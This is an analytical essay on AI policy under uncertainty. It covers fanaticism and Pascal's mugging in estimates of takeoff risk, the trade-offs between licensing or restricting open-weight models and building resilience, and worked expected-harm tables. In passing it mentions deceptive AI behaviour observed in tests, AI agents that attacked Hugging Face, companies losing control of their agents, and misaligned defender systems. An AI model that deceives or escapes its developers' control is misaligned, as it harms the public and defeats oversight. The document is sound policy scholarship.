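Timidity seems less sensible when the alternatives change in small steps. A timid person might say that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large. Now suppose an engineer alters the rescue so that, whenever it would have succeeded, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of a fault, in which case it saves 999. That seems much better. The engineer repeats the change, each time multiplying the usual number saved by ten and reducing the number saved when the fault occurs by one. After 1,000 changes, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people, and nobody is saved if the fault occurs. To maintain her view, the timid person has to reject at least one of these changes, even though each loses only one more life, and only when the fault occurs.

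The usual way to make timidity precise is to put an upper limit on value or utility. If no number of happy days could be worth more than a billion units in total, the mugger's offer would be worth at most

10⁻¹⁶ × 10⁹ = 0.0000001 units,

and Pascal would keep his wallet.

A limit on value makes further gains almost worthless to someone who is already close to it. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life nearly reaches the limit, and a person will get that many years if a coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. She is then offered 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads instead, in exchange for one extra second of misery on tails. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the limit would require her to refuse, even though neither outcome has a tiny probability.

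Odder still, if the limit applies to the total good in the universe, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty might be trivial because things went very well in some remote galaxy long ago. A limit also doesn't rule out favoring long shots. Suppose a society's history seems to have been excellent, but there is an unlikely conspiracy theory that it was terrible. Helping a few people only if the theory is true could be better than modestly helping everyone, because if the theory is false, total value is already so near the limit that helping everyone adds almost nothing.

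Limits are even harder to defend for harms, which matter more for AI. Another year of suffering doesn't seem less bad just because many came before it. Someone who caps the badness of suffering might refuse to make a disaster vastly smaller if that made it slightly more likely.

### Treating small probabilities as zero

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton has defended this idea, which he calls Nicolausian discounting. According to Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), Monton's main argument is that people live only once. Maximising expected value is a good policy for someone who can repeat a bet until the wins and losses average out. But a person who took a bet like Pascal's every day would need about 27 trillion years, on average, to win once.

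Wilkinson grants that this is a good reason to ignore tiny chances in choices about one's own life. He finds it less convincing in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on many people's choices, and if enough people take very unlikely gambles, some will succeed. This reply works better for separate rescues than for human extinction, which can happen only once and so can't be averaged over many cases.

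Discounting also requires a threshold. Suppose a person ignores every probability below one in 10,000 and otherwise maximises expected value. On the ladder above, she accepts the first 916 trades and refuses the 917th, though it is no worse than the others. She avoids the last 84 trades but still gives up a guaranteed year of life for about one chance in 10,000.

It is also unclear what the threshold should apply to. A person with a 50% chance of ten more happy years could spend those years in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. If she ignores all of them, she treats the 50% chance as worthless. Similarly, a forecaster could divide a 5% chance of takeoff into thousands of detailed scenarios and dismiss each one.

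Beckstead and Thomas fix this by applying the threshold to the ends of the range of outcomes. An outcome counts as extreme if the chance of something at least that good, or at least that bad, is below the threshold, and extreme outcomes are used only to break ties. A takeoff with a 5% probability would then count in full, however many specific scenarios it was divided into. But at the threshold, a tiny difference in probability still outweighs any difference in the stakes. The prospect of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives could be no better than the prospect of creating one if its probability was a trillionth of a percent below the threshold.

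### Why Wilkinson accepts fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks these alternatives are worse than fanaticism. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives, and he concludes that the donor should fund it.

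He admits that this seems absurd, but argues that people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. In another, subjects wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. This evidence supports planning for a 1% risk more than it supports funding positronium research, because it shows that people can wrongly ignore probabilities as large as 1%, but not whether they are also wrong about minute ones.

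Another of Wilkinson's arguments concerns scale. Suppose someone would rather save 1,000 lives for certain than have a one in a billion chance of saving any number of lives, however large. If she would take the one in a billion chance when the alternative was saving only one life for certain, her answer changes only because the numbers of lives are 1,000 times larger. If she would still refuse it, and would also refuse it in favor of any smaller certain benefit, there must be two probabilities, arbitrarily close together, where no prize at the lower one is better than a trivial prize at the higher one. This is a serious problem for people who think each additional life adds the same value, but people who think value has a limit have already accepted that scale matters.

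His strangest argument concerns someone who cares about the total good in the universe, past and present, and is very unsure how much good there was in the Indus Valley civilisation, which ended more than 3,000 years ago. If her uncertainty has the right shape, with enough probability on extreme values, then adding that unknown amount to both options makes the long shot at least as likely as the sure thing to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. The long shot must then be better. But if she rejects fanaticism, she also knows that she would no longer prefer the long shot once she had researched the Indus Valley for years and learned the truth, whatever it was. It seems irrational for her choice to depend on whether she does the research.

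Wilkinson reports Tarsney's argument that real uncertainty about distant places, such as how many inhabited planets there are, has roughly the right shape. If so, people should accept many long shots with a chance of one in a billion, and perhaps much less, even if fanaticism is false. But the argument applies only if they count good and bad everywhere in the universe, which few governments would consider their job.

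Someone who doubts fanaticism may still have to act as a fanatic. Beckstead and Thomas consider a person who is unsure which ethical theory is right and maximises expected utility across all the theories she considers possible. If even one of those theories puts no limit on value, the combination has no limit either, so she has to act fanatically. They think this could equally be a reason not to handle moral uncertainty that way.

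Every solution to Pascal's mugging has at least one consequence that seems absurd, so a government can't wait for philosophers to agree on one. It can instead check whether its decision depends on which solution is correct.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on infinities

Narayanan and Kapoor touch on this worry in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they remark that calculations involving infinities tend to lead to absurd conclusions.

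Critics are right that infinite values cause problems for expected-value reasoning. If extinction is infinitely bad, a 5% risk and a 1% risk have the same infinite expected harm, so cutting the risk from 5% to 1% appears to achieve nothing. A planner can avoid this by always preferring the lower probability of extinction, but then she has to sacrifice any finite good to reduce the risk by one in a trillion. Beckstead and Thomas describe a future society that is almost certain that infinite value is impossible, and is right. If it reasoned this way, it would probably spend nearly everything it had on looking for infinite value instead of building a utopia.

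But the problem remains without the infinities. When Pascal begins to wonder whether he is confused about infinity, Bostrom's mugger assures him that his powers are finite, and Pascal still hands over his wallet. Very large finite numbers are enough to produce absurd conclusions if the probabilities can be as small as anyone likes, so Narayanan and Kapoor understate their case in this respect.

Their remark is a good reply to anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, but it doesn't apply to calculations like Shulman and Thornley's, which count only people alive today.

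### Which takeoff probabilities are Pascalian?

*Pascal's mugging*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people sometimes apply the term to any case with very high stakes. A Pascal's mugging also requires a tiny probability. The table shows what difference the probability makes if a takeoff would cause human extinction, using a population of eight billion and the earlier figure of 10¹⁶ future lives.

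| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths among people alive today | Expected loss of future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 million | 500 trillion |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 10 trillion |
| One in a trillion | 0.008 | 10,000 |

A 5% probability is too high to raise the problem of fanaticism. A person who ignored probabilities below one in 10,000 would still count a 5% risk, and so would a person who capped the total harm at eight billion deaths. Most people would think it reckless to board an aeroplane with a 5% chance of crashing. Rejecting the 5% estimate, or doubting that any policy would help, is a separate objection.

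A probability of 0.1% isn't Pascalian either. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely prevent, reduce or insure against risks of about one in a million, which are a thousand times smaller. The objection can still fail at this probability if the takeoff isn't harmful enough. To account for most of the expected harm, the takeoff would have to be about 1,000 times as harmful as gradual change. Extinction might be that harmful, but a temporary economic collapse probably wouldn't be.

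At a probability of one in a trillion, the expected number of deaths among people alive today is less than 0.01. The risk looks important only because of future lives, so at this probability the argument does resemble Pascal's mugging, and anyone who rejects fanaticism has good reason to reject the argument.

The extinction tournament's median forecasts were 0.38% and 3%. If these are even roughly right, the risk belongs with ordinary risks. Even if both forecasts were a thousand times too high, the true probabilities would still be above one in a million.

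A supporter of the objection can slide from the ordinary argument to the Pascalian one without noticing. She begins with a 5% chance of takeoff. When someone challenges the number, she answers that the future is so vast that the exact probability hardly matters. Her conclusion is now harder to refute, but people can reject it much more easily because it depends on fanaticism. Her reasoning is also too broad, since it would favour any other project with a minute chance of saving the future.

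The earlier point that a reassuring safety report might be mistaken needs similar care, because the mugger makes the same argument when he reminds Pascal that everyone is fallible. Fallibility is a good reason not to set a probability at exactly zero, but it doesn't help a planner decide between one in 100 and one in 10 quadrillion. The planner needs evidence about how the disaster would happen. There is some evidence of this kind for AI, such as the deceptive behaviour researchers have seen in tests, but none for the mugger's magic.

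### The smaller chance of making a difference

The probability of a catastrophe can be much higher than the probability that a particular person or policy will prevent it. Suppose 10,000 researchers would together cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 4%. Each would lower it by one in a million on average, which would still save an expected 8,000 lives among people alive today. The Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry compares such work to voting, where a single ballot almost never decides the result but people still have reason to cast one.

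The worry returns for smaller contributions. If the same reduction in risk cost $10 billion, a donor who gave $100 would lower the probability of extinction by one in 10 billion. That would save 0.8 of a life in expectation, which is an excellent return on $100, but the donation will almost certainly make no difference. If all 100 million donors declined to give for that reason, a programme that would save 80 million lives in expectation would go unfunded. This suggests that they should judge the programme as a whole. Still, no donor controls what the others do, and a donor who prefers to fund something nearly certain to help isn't making an obvious mistake.

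Governments are less exposed to this problem, because a large one can pay for the whole programme or pass laws that bind every developer in the country. If a law would cut the chance of a takeoff by a tenth, from 5% to 4.5%, it has a one in 200 chance of making the difference, which is high enough to take seriously without a theory of fanaticism.

The worry comes back for governments if a law's effect on the risk is tiny, or if nobody knows whether the law would raise or lower it. Suppose a law might change the probability of extinction by one in 10 billion. Counting only people alive today, that change is worth less than one life, so the government should decide based on the law's ordinary costs and benefits. With 10¹⁶ future lives included, the change is worth a million lives, and the law looks compulsory if it lowers the risk and indefensible if it raises it. The decision would then depend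 on the direction of an effect far too small to measure.

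## Licensing and open-weight models: choosing when policies conflict

Many proposed AI policies would help in both the gradual world and the takeoff world, or do little harm in either. The hard choice is whether governments should restrict access to the most powerful models, or let access spread and build defences against misuse.

Open-weight models make the choice between conflicting policies unavoidable. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, modify it and often remove its safeguards. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Licensing would restrict access earlier by requiring developers to get permission before they build or distribute a powerful model.

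### Resilience

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe resilience as preparing to limit damage without having to predict each danger. For example, the best defences against email fraud are filters that catch the messages and browsers that block the fake websites, and nobody restricts who may write an email.

They sort their proposals into four groups:

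- **Protecting society in general:** support for the free press, fair labour markets and other foundations of democracy that AI may weaken.
- **Building capacity:** research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers, technical experts in government, international cooperation and public education about AI.
- **Direct defences:** early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and researchers, and incentives for defenders, such as software developers, to use AI.
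- **Wide access:** competition between AI companies, open model releases, and several regulators instead of one.

They call everything except wide access "no regret", because they expect it to help however AI develops. They want governments to be ready to reverse wide access, because it could make a superintelligence harder to control.

Resilience also appeals to people whose main concern is national power. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for RAND, Jackson (2026) treats resilience as a core part of a competitive national AI strategy.

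### The case against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation policies limit how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI. They include export controls on chips, licences for developers and bans on open-weight release. Narayanan and Kapoor think these policies would be very hard to enforce. Many organisations already publish their code, data and training methods, and criminals can ignore a licensing rule. Governments could monitor the data centres where companies train models, but they would have to monitor more and more of them as training gets cheaper.

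Restrictions can quickly become outdated. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the bill would probably still not have covered the model.

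Narayanan and Kapoor also call nonproliferation brittle, because a single leak can defeat it. Suppose five companies hold licences, and each has a 5% chance per year of having its model stolen. The chance of at least one theft within five years is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. After a theft, a country that had relied on the licences and neglected its other defences would be badly exposed.

Concentration creates further weaknesses. If thousands of products use the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit them all, as the makers of computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers at a few companies would have the deep access to leading models that safety research needs.

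Central control may also encourage dangerous designs. A company that doesn't trust its users might let the AI system decide which requests are safe, and the system could do so more accurately with access to each user's search history. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this gives AI systems more autonomy and more private data, and that safety depends on limiting both.

### Liberty and legitimacy

Narayanan and Kapoor might object to a licensing law even if governments could enforce it, because they hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom for reasons that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence solely because of a forecast of superintelligence would violate this principle, since many informed people reject the forecast. The principle does allow governments to pay for research on AI risks, because nobody has to stop doing anything.

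Narayanan and Kapoor think the dispute over SB 1047 shows that this matters in practice. Some of the bill's opponents were companies protecting their profits, but others were scholars and advocates of progress. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of these scholars and advocates thought the government was exceeding its authority for reasons that would convince only people who already feared an AI catastrophe.

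Alexander asks whether Narayanan and Kapoor's own wish to stop AI from entrenching discrimination would pass the same test. It might, because many democracies already prohibit discrimination, and applying an old rule to a new tool needs less justification. But the result depends heavily on which beliefs count as controversial, and that can change. After AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody could reasonably dismiss the possibility that a company might lose control of its agents while testing them, although the idea that such agents will become superintelligent is still controversial.

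The principle also puts the whole burden of justification on the person who wants a restriction. Someone who believes there is a 5% chance of a lethal takeoff could answer that a company that risks causing one endangers people without their consent. Governments routinely forbid companies to expose the public to much smaller risks, although officials can usually measure those.

### What counts as extraordinary intervention

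In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor replied to Thompson in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and explained which policies they regard as extraordinary. They look for these features:

- The policy is precautionary, so it restricts an activity before anyone has shown that the activity does harm.
- It limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose products criminals misuse.
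- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order.

The more of these features a policy has, the more justification it needs. A licensing law passed by a legislature would be precautionary and would burden companies for other people's crimes, but it would at least have gone through the normal process. A presidential order that banned new models in advance would have every feature on the list.

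Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with nuclear weapons. Limiting the spread of those weapons has taken a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It has been possible partly because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, and the United States already restricts their export. They consider these restrictions modest but doubt they can keep dangerous abilities from spreading, because freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

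They conclude that nonproliferation can provide only a few months of delay, and that governments should use the time to build resilience. The value of that delay depends on how fast AI changes society. Four months hardly matters if the change takes decades, but it is a third of a takeoff that lasts a year, and could be very valuable to anyone with a plan for using it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that restrictions would escalate. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized distributing bomb-making instructions on the internet. The federal government also restricted exports of encryption software and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the encryption rules, and encryption became essential to online banking. They acknowledge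 that society has accepted new government powers at other times, such as when terrorists' use of dynamite led to more surveillance.

Slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, so they rely on defenders gaining more from AI than attackers do. They have some evidence for this in cybersecurity. Automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and although anyone can download them, they are now used mainly for defense. Defenses were weaker in the early years of the internet, when for a short time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Governments can help prevent biological attacks, whether or not the attacker uses AI, by tracking dangerous materials and screening orders to synthetic biology companies.

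By September, Kapoor and Narayanan were less confident about cybersecurity. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they wrote that more capable agents might plausibly upset the balance between attackers and defenders. They also admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

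This weakens one of their original arguments. In 2025 they said that restricting AI's ability to find software flaws would be counterproductive unless the balance changed, and they now think it might change. They still don't propose licensing, but they want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and standards for how those companies are run, as a way to "pace the frontier". Such standards would constrain the developers themselves, so they are closer to restriction than most of the 2025 programme.

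### Do open models force a choice?

Alexander thinks the conflict over open models is largely imaginary. In his reply for the AI Futures Project, he calls it a strawman to suggest that people who fear superintelligence want to ban open-source AI and leave corporations alone. He expects corporate systems to become dangerous long before open ones and would regulate those first. He adds that most attempts at safety regulation have included exemptions for open-source projects. Limits on large companies, or a treaty under which the United States and China both slowed down, would reduce both the risk of misalignment and the risk of concentrated power.

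Exempting open models postpones the conflict but may not remove it. Suppose a company's model becomes dangerous in January and open models catch up in July. Until July, the government can regulate the company and leave open models alone. After that, it must restrict open models too or accept that anyone can get the dangerous ability. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how far open models lag behind, the exemption would work for only a few months. Alexander could answer that a treaty might slow open models as well, but it would then have to cover them in practice.

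He also doubts that spreading AI widely would help governments respond to surprises. He asks whether a government that wanted to tighten sanctions on terrorists after an attack would find it easier with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. This is a good argument about emergencies in which someone has to shut a system down, but a weaker one against resilience that comes from hospitals, power companies and software developers each improving their own defences.

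A harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that the defenders' AI may be untrustworthy. Alexander argues that no defence is possible if the attackers' and defenders' systems are both misaligned, though he allows that one might be possible if only some systems are misaligned. This problem affects even the "no regret" proposals, which include encouraging defenders to use AI. In a takeoff, doing so could give a misaligned system access to the software that runs hospitals and power grids. Narayanan and Kapoor would give each system only the access it needs, so the proposal is "no regret" only if those limits hold.

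Others are less concerned with takeoff. Microsoft (2026) published an open letter supporting open-weight models, which compares them to open-source software and argues that American leadership in AI depends on a strong open ecosystem, not on any one model. Companies that sell computing power have a commercial interest in that outcome, but Narayanan and Kapoor share the letter's view on competition.

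Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes a compromise that combines stronger safeguards, more resilient societies and clear standards for when a developer may release a model openly. One suggested safeguard is to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge before release. Critics say that this can damage useful abilities or that people can get around it. Narayanan and Kapoor class such techniques as nonproliferation, so even this compromise includes something they would generally oppose.

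Because nobody can undo an open release, there is reason to delay one when better evidence is coming soon, as there was with the asteroid. A government can end the delay whenever it likes, but until it does, defenders and independent researchers don't have the model either.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, think governments can put off most of this choice if they prepare for it. They would have governments avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate competently later. Recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years, they argue, so a government that waits for proof of danger will start too late.

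Their proposals include reports from AI companies to government, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security against theft, and higher pay for technical staff. Many of these would cost companies very little. For example, one rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months.

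They also want more flexible laws, such as "if-then" rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, like a model showing a dangerous ability. To avoid the problem with SB 1047, they would let an agency define which models a law covers and update the definition as the technology changes.

The proposal is "radical" because they would commit almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to it. They say so much is at stake that even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify that commitment a thousand times over.

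That depends on the size of the benefit. In the two-world example, a measure with a 5% chance of cutting takeoff harm by 1% would prevent

0.05 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.025

units of expected harm. Policy A, the earlier measure that cut gradual-world harm by 20%, would prevent 76 times as much. The calculation also leaves out the chance that a measure does harm, which could cancel the benefit. Governments might well be able to afford both measures, but they don't have unlimited political capital or unlimited time from their best officials.

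Winter and Bullock consider the objection that a government with more power to regulate will be more likely to misuse it. They reply that reporting rules and skilled staff are hard to abuse, and they deliberately leave out broader emergency powers. They cite a dispute in which the Department of War appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation.

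This worry is reasonable, but acting on it leaves a gap where the case for preparation is strongest. They acknowledge that the classic loss-of-control scenarios require fast, decisive action by the executive. A government might understand a takeoff perfectly and still lack the legal power to stop it. If-then rules could help, provided legislators agreed on them beforehand and courts could check how officials used them.

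### The harm that each policy leaves

The table applies the two-world example to this choice. The numbers are invented, and they make the options nearly equal to show more easily what changes the result. The probability of a takeoff is again 5%.

| Policy | Harm in gradual world | Harm in takeoff world | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 1,000 | 59.5 |
| Resilience | 8 | 1,000 | 57.6 |
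| Restriction | 11 | 950 | 57.95 |
| A measure useful in both worlds | 9 | 980 | 57.55 |

Resilience reduces everyday harm but does nothing about a takeoff. Restriction makes a takeoff less harmful, but it also concentrates the industry, which makes the gradual world worse. Of the two, resilience leaves slightly less expected harm, though nearly all of what remains is in the takeoff world.

Restriction becomes better when its advantage in a takeoff outweighs its disadvantage otherwise, which is to say when

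50*p* > 3(1 − *p*),

or when *p* is above about 5.7%. A planner who thinks the probability is 5% and one who thinks it is 6% should therefore choose different policies.

The measure useful in both worlds might be better security against model theft, which would protect against criminals now and against a rival company or state during a takeoff. It leaves the least expected harm when *p* is between about 4.8% and 6.25%, though it isn't the best option in either world. A planner who is unsure whether *p* is above or below 5.7% has a good reason to start with security.

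Other changes to the assumptions would also reverse the result. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, which the American government often does badly. If resilience achieved only four-fifths of the promised reduction in gradual-world harm, that harm would be 8.4 and expected harm 57.98, so restriction would be the better choice. The same would be true if restriction lowered the probability of a takeoff from 5% to 4.96%, a change too small to detect.

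### Rules that don't need a probability

Since people disagree so much about *p*, a planner might prefer a rule that doesn't use it, such as choosing the policy with the least bad worst case. The takeoff world is the worst case under every policy, and harm there is lowest under restriction, at 950 units, so this rule selects restriction.

Another rule, minimax regret, picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret. A policy's regret in each world is the extra harm it leads to compared with the best choice there. Restriction has a maximum regret of 3 units, in the gradual world, compared with 50 for resilience, in the takeoff world, and 30 for the measure useful in both worlds. The planner therefore chooses restriction again.

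These seemingly cautious rules would give the same answer even if the chance of a takeoff were one in a trillion. In that respect they are more extreme than the expected-harm rule, which critics call fanatical. Minimax regret also depends on how the planner measures regret. If she measures it in percentages, restriction is 37.5% worse than the best policy in the gradual world, while resilience is only about 5% worse than the best policy in a takeoff, so she would then choose resilience.

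### When nobody knows whether a policy helps

All these comparisons assume that restriction makes a takeoff less harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor think it could make one more harmful, by weakening other defences and encouraging companies to build more autonomous systems. Winter and Bullock point out that limits on AI in democracies might leave the research to authoritarian states. If restriction raised takeoff harm to 1,050, resilience would be better than restriction in both worlds, and so under every rule.

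A planner is more likely to be unsure of the direction. Let *s* be the probability that restriction cuts takeoff harm by 50 units, and suppose that otherwise it adds 50. Restriction then leaves less expected harm than resilience when

*p*(100*s* − 50) > 3(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 5%, even complete certainty that restriction helps isn't enough to justify it, as the table showed. If *p* is 10%, the planner has to be more than 77% sure that it helps, and if *p* is 20%, more than 62% sure. The required confidence never falls below 50%, however high *p* is, so someone who thinks a takeoff is very likely but has no idea whether restriction would help or hurt has no reason to choose it.

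Uncertainty about direction also affects the cautious rules. Restriction's worst case is now 1,050, so the worst-case rule favours resilience. Minimax regret gives a tie, with a maximum regret of 50 units of harm.

Supporters of open release have the same problem, because open release might help independent researchers find ways to control AI or give more developers the means to start a takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that open models make research on risks easier, while closed ones may make it easier to monitor how people use AI. Further research on these effects would probably help a planner more than another estimate of *p*.

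### Robust decision-making

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a method called robust decision-making for situations of deep uncertainty, in which people can't agree on the probabilities, the model or the value of the outcomes. Analysts start with a proposed policy rather than a forecast. They test it in many simulated futures, identify the conditions under which it fails, revise it and test it again. They look for a policy that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any.

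The 5.7% threshold is a very small example of such a test. Resilience becomes the wrong choice once *p*, the probability of a takeoff, passes that level. The threshold is not an estimate of *p*, but a planner can ask what evidence would suggest that *p* had passed it, and agree beforehand on what to do if that evidence appears.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to governments. They criticise the usual practice of ranking risks by likelihood and impact and then preparing for those at the top. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans didn't anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread, like the one that causes COVID-19. The national risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away.

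Mengesha and colleagues instead collect varied scenarios and ask what a government would need to be able to do in each. The scenarios cover loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. They score each ability by whether and how much it would help, and by its side effects. They give no scenario more weight than another.

In the pilot, most decision rules produced nearly the same ranking. The abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. If that holds in a larger study, a government could begin preparing before anyone settles how likely a takeoff is or how cautious to be. The evidence is thin so far, because the researchers rated only 13 of 65 abilities, no more than twice each, and did the rating themselves. They also say that most of their scenarios resemble a takeoff more than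 slow change.

The rules agree here, unlike in the policy table, partly because the leading abilities are forms of coordination, which would help in nearly any crisis. The disagreement returned when Mengesha and colleagues looked at what only the most extreme scenarios required, which was the ability to contain AI by controlling computing power, models, their deployment and the infrastructure they run on. An open release makes containment much harder, because the government would have to find every copy of the model. So a government can do much of its preparation, but not all of it, without choosing between resilience and restriction.

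### What governments had done by late 2026

Governments have mostly adopted measures that both sides support. Winter and Bullock observe that the main AI safety laws consist largely of transparency or reporting rules. California's SB 53 requires leading AI companies to publish their safety policies and protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar transparency rules. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for more detailed documents, some of which go to a regulator.

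The American federal government has done less. The proposed rule to require regular reports from AI companies lapsed after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Congress had not passed a general transparency law by the spring of 2026, although Narayanan and Kapoor want one, and so do their critics. Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times the funding of its American counterpart. But in 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposal that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, so states could still enforce theirs.

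None of these laws amounts to a licensing system or a ban on open-weight models. The clearest nonproliferation measure in force is the American control on chip exports. No government has funded resilience on the scale that Narayanan and Kapoor want. When Kapoor and colleagues announced their new research lab, they called resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and said they expected highly capable models to remain widely available.

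For now, AI companies themselves decide many of the restrictions on their models. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released a similar model to the public without warning.
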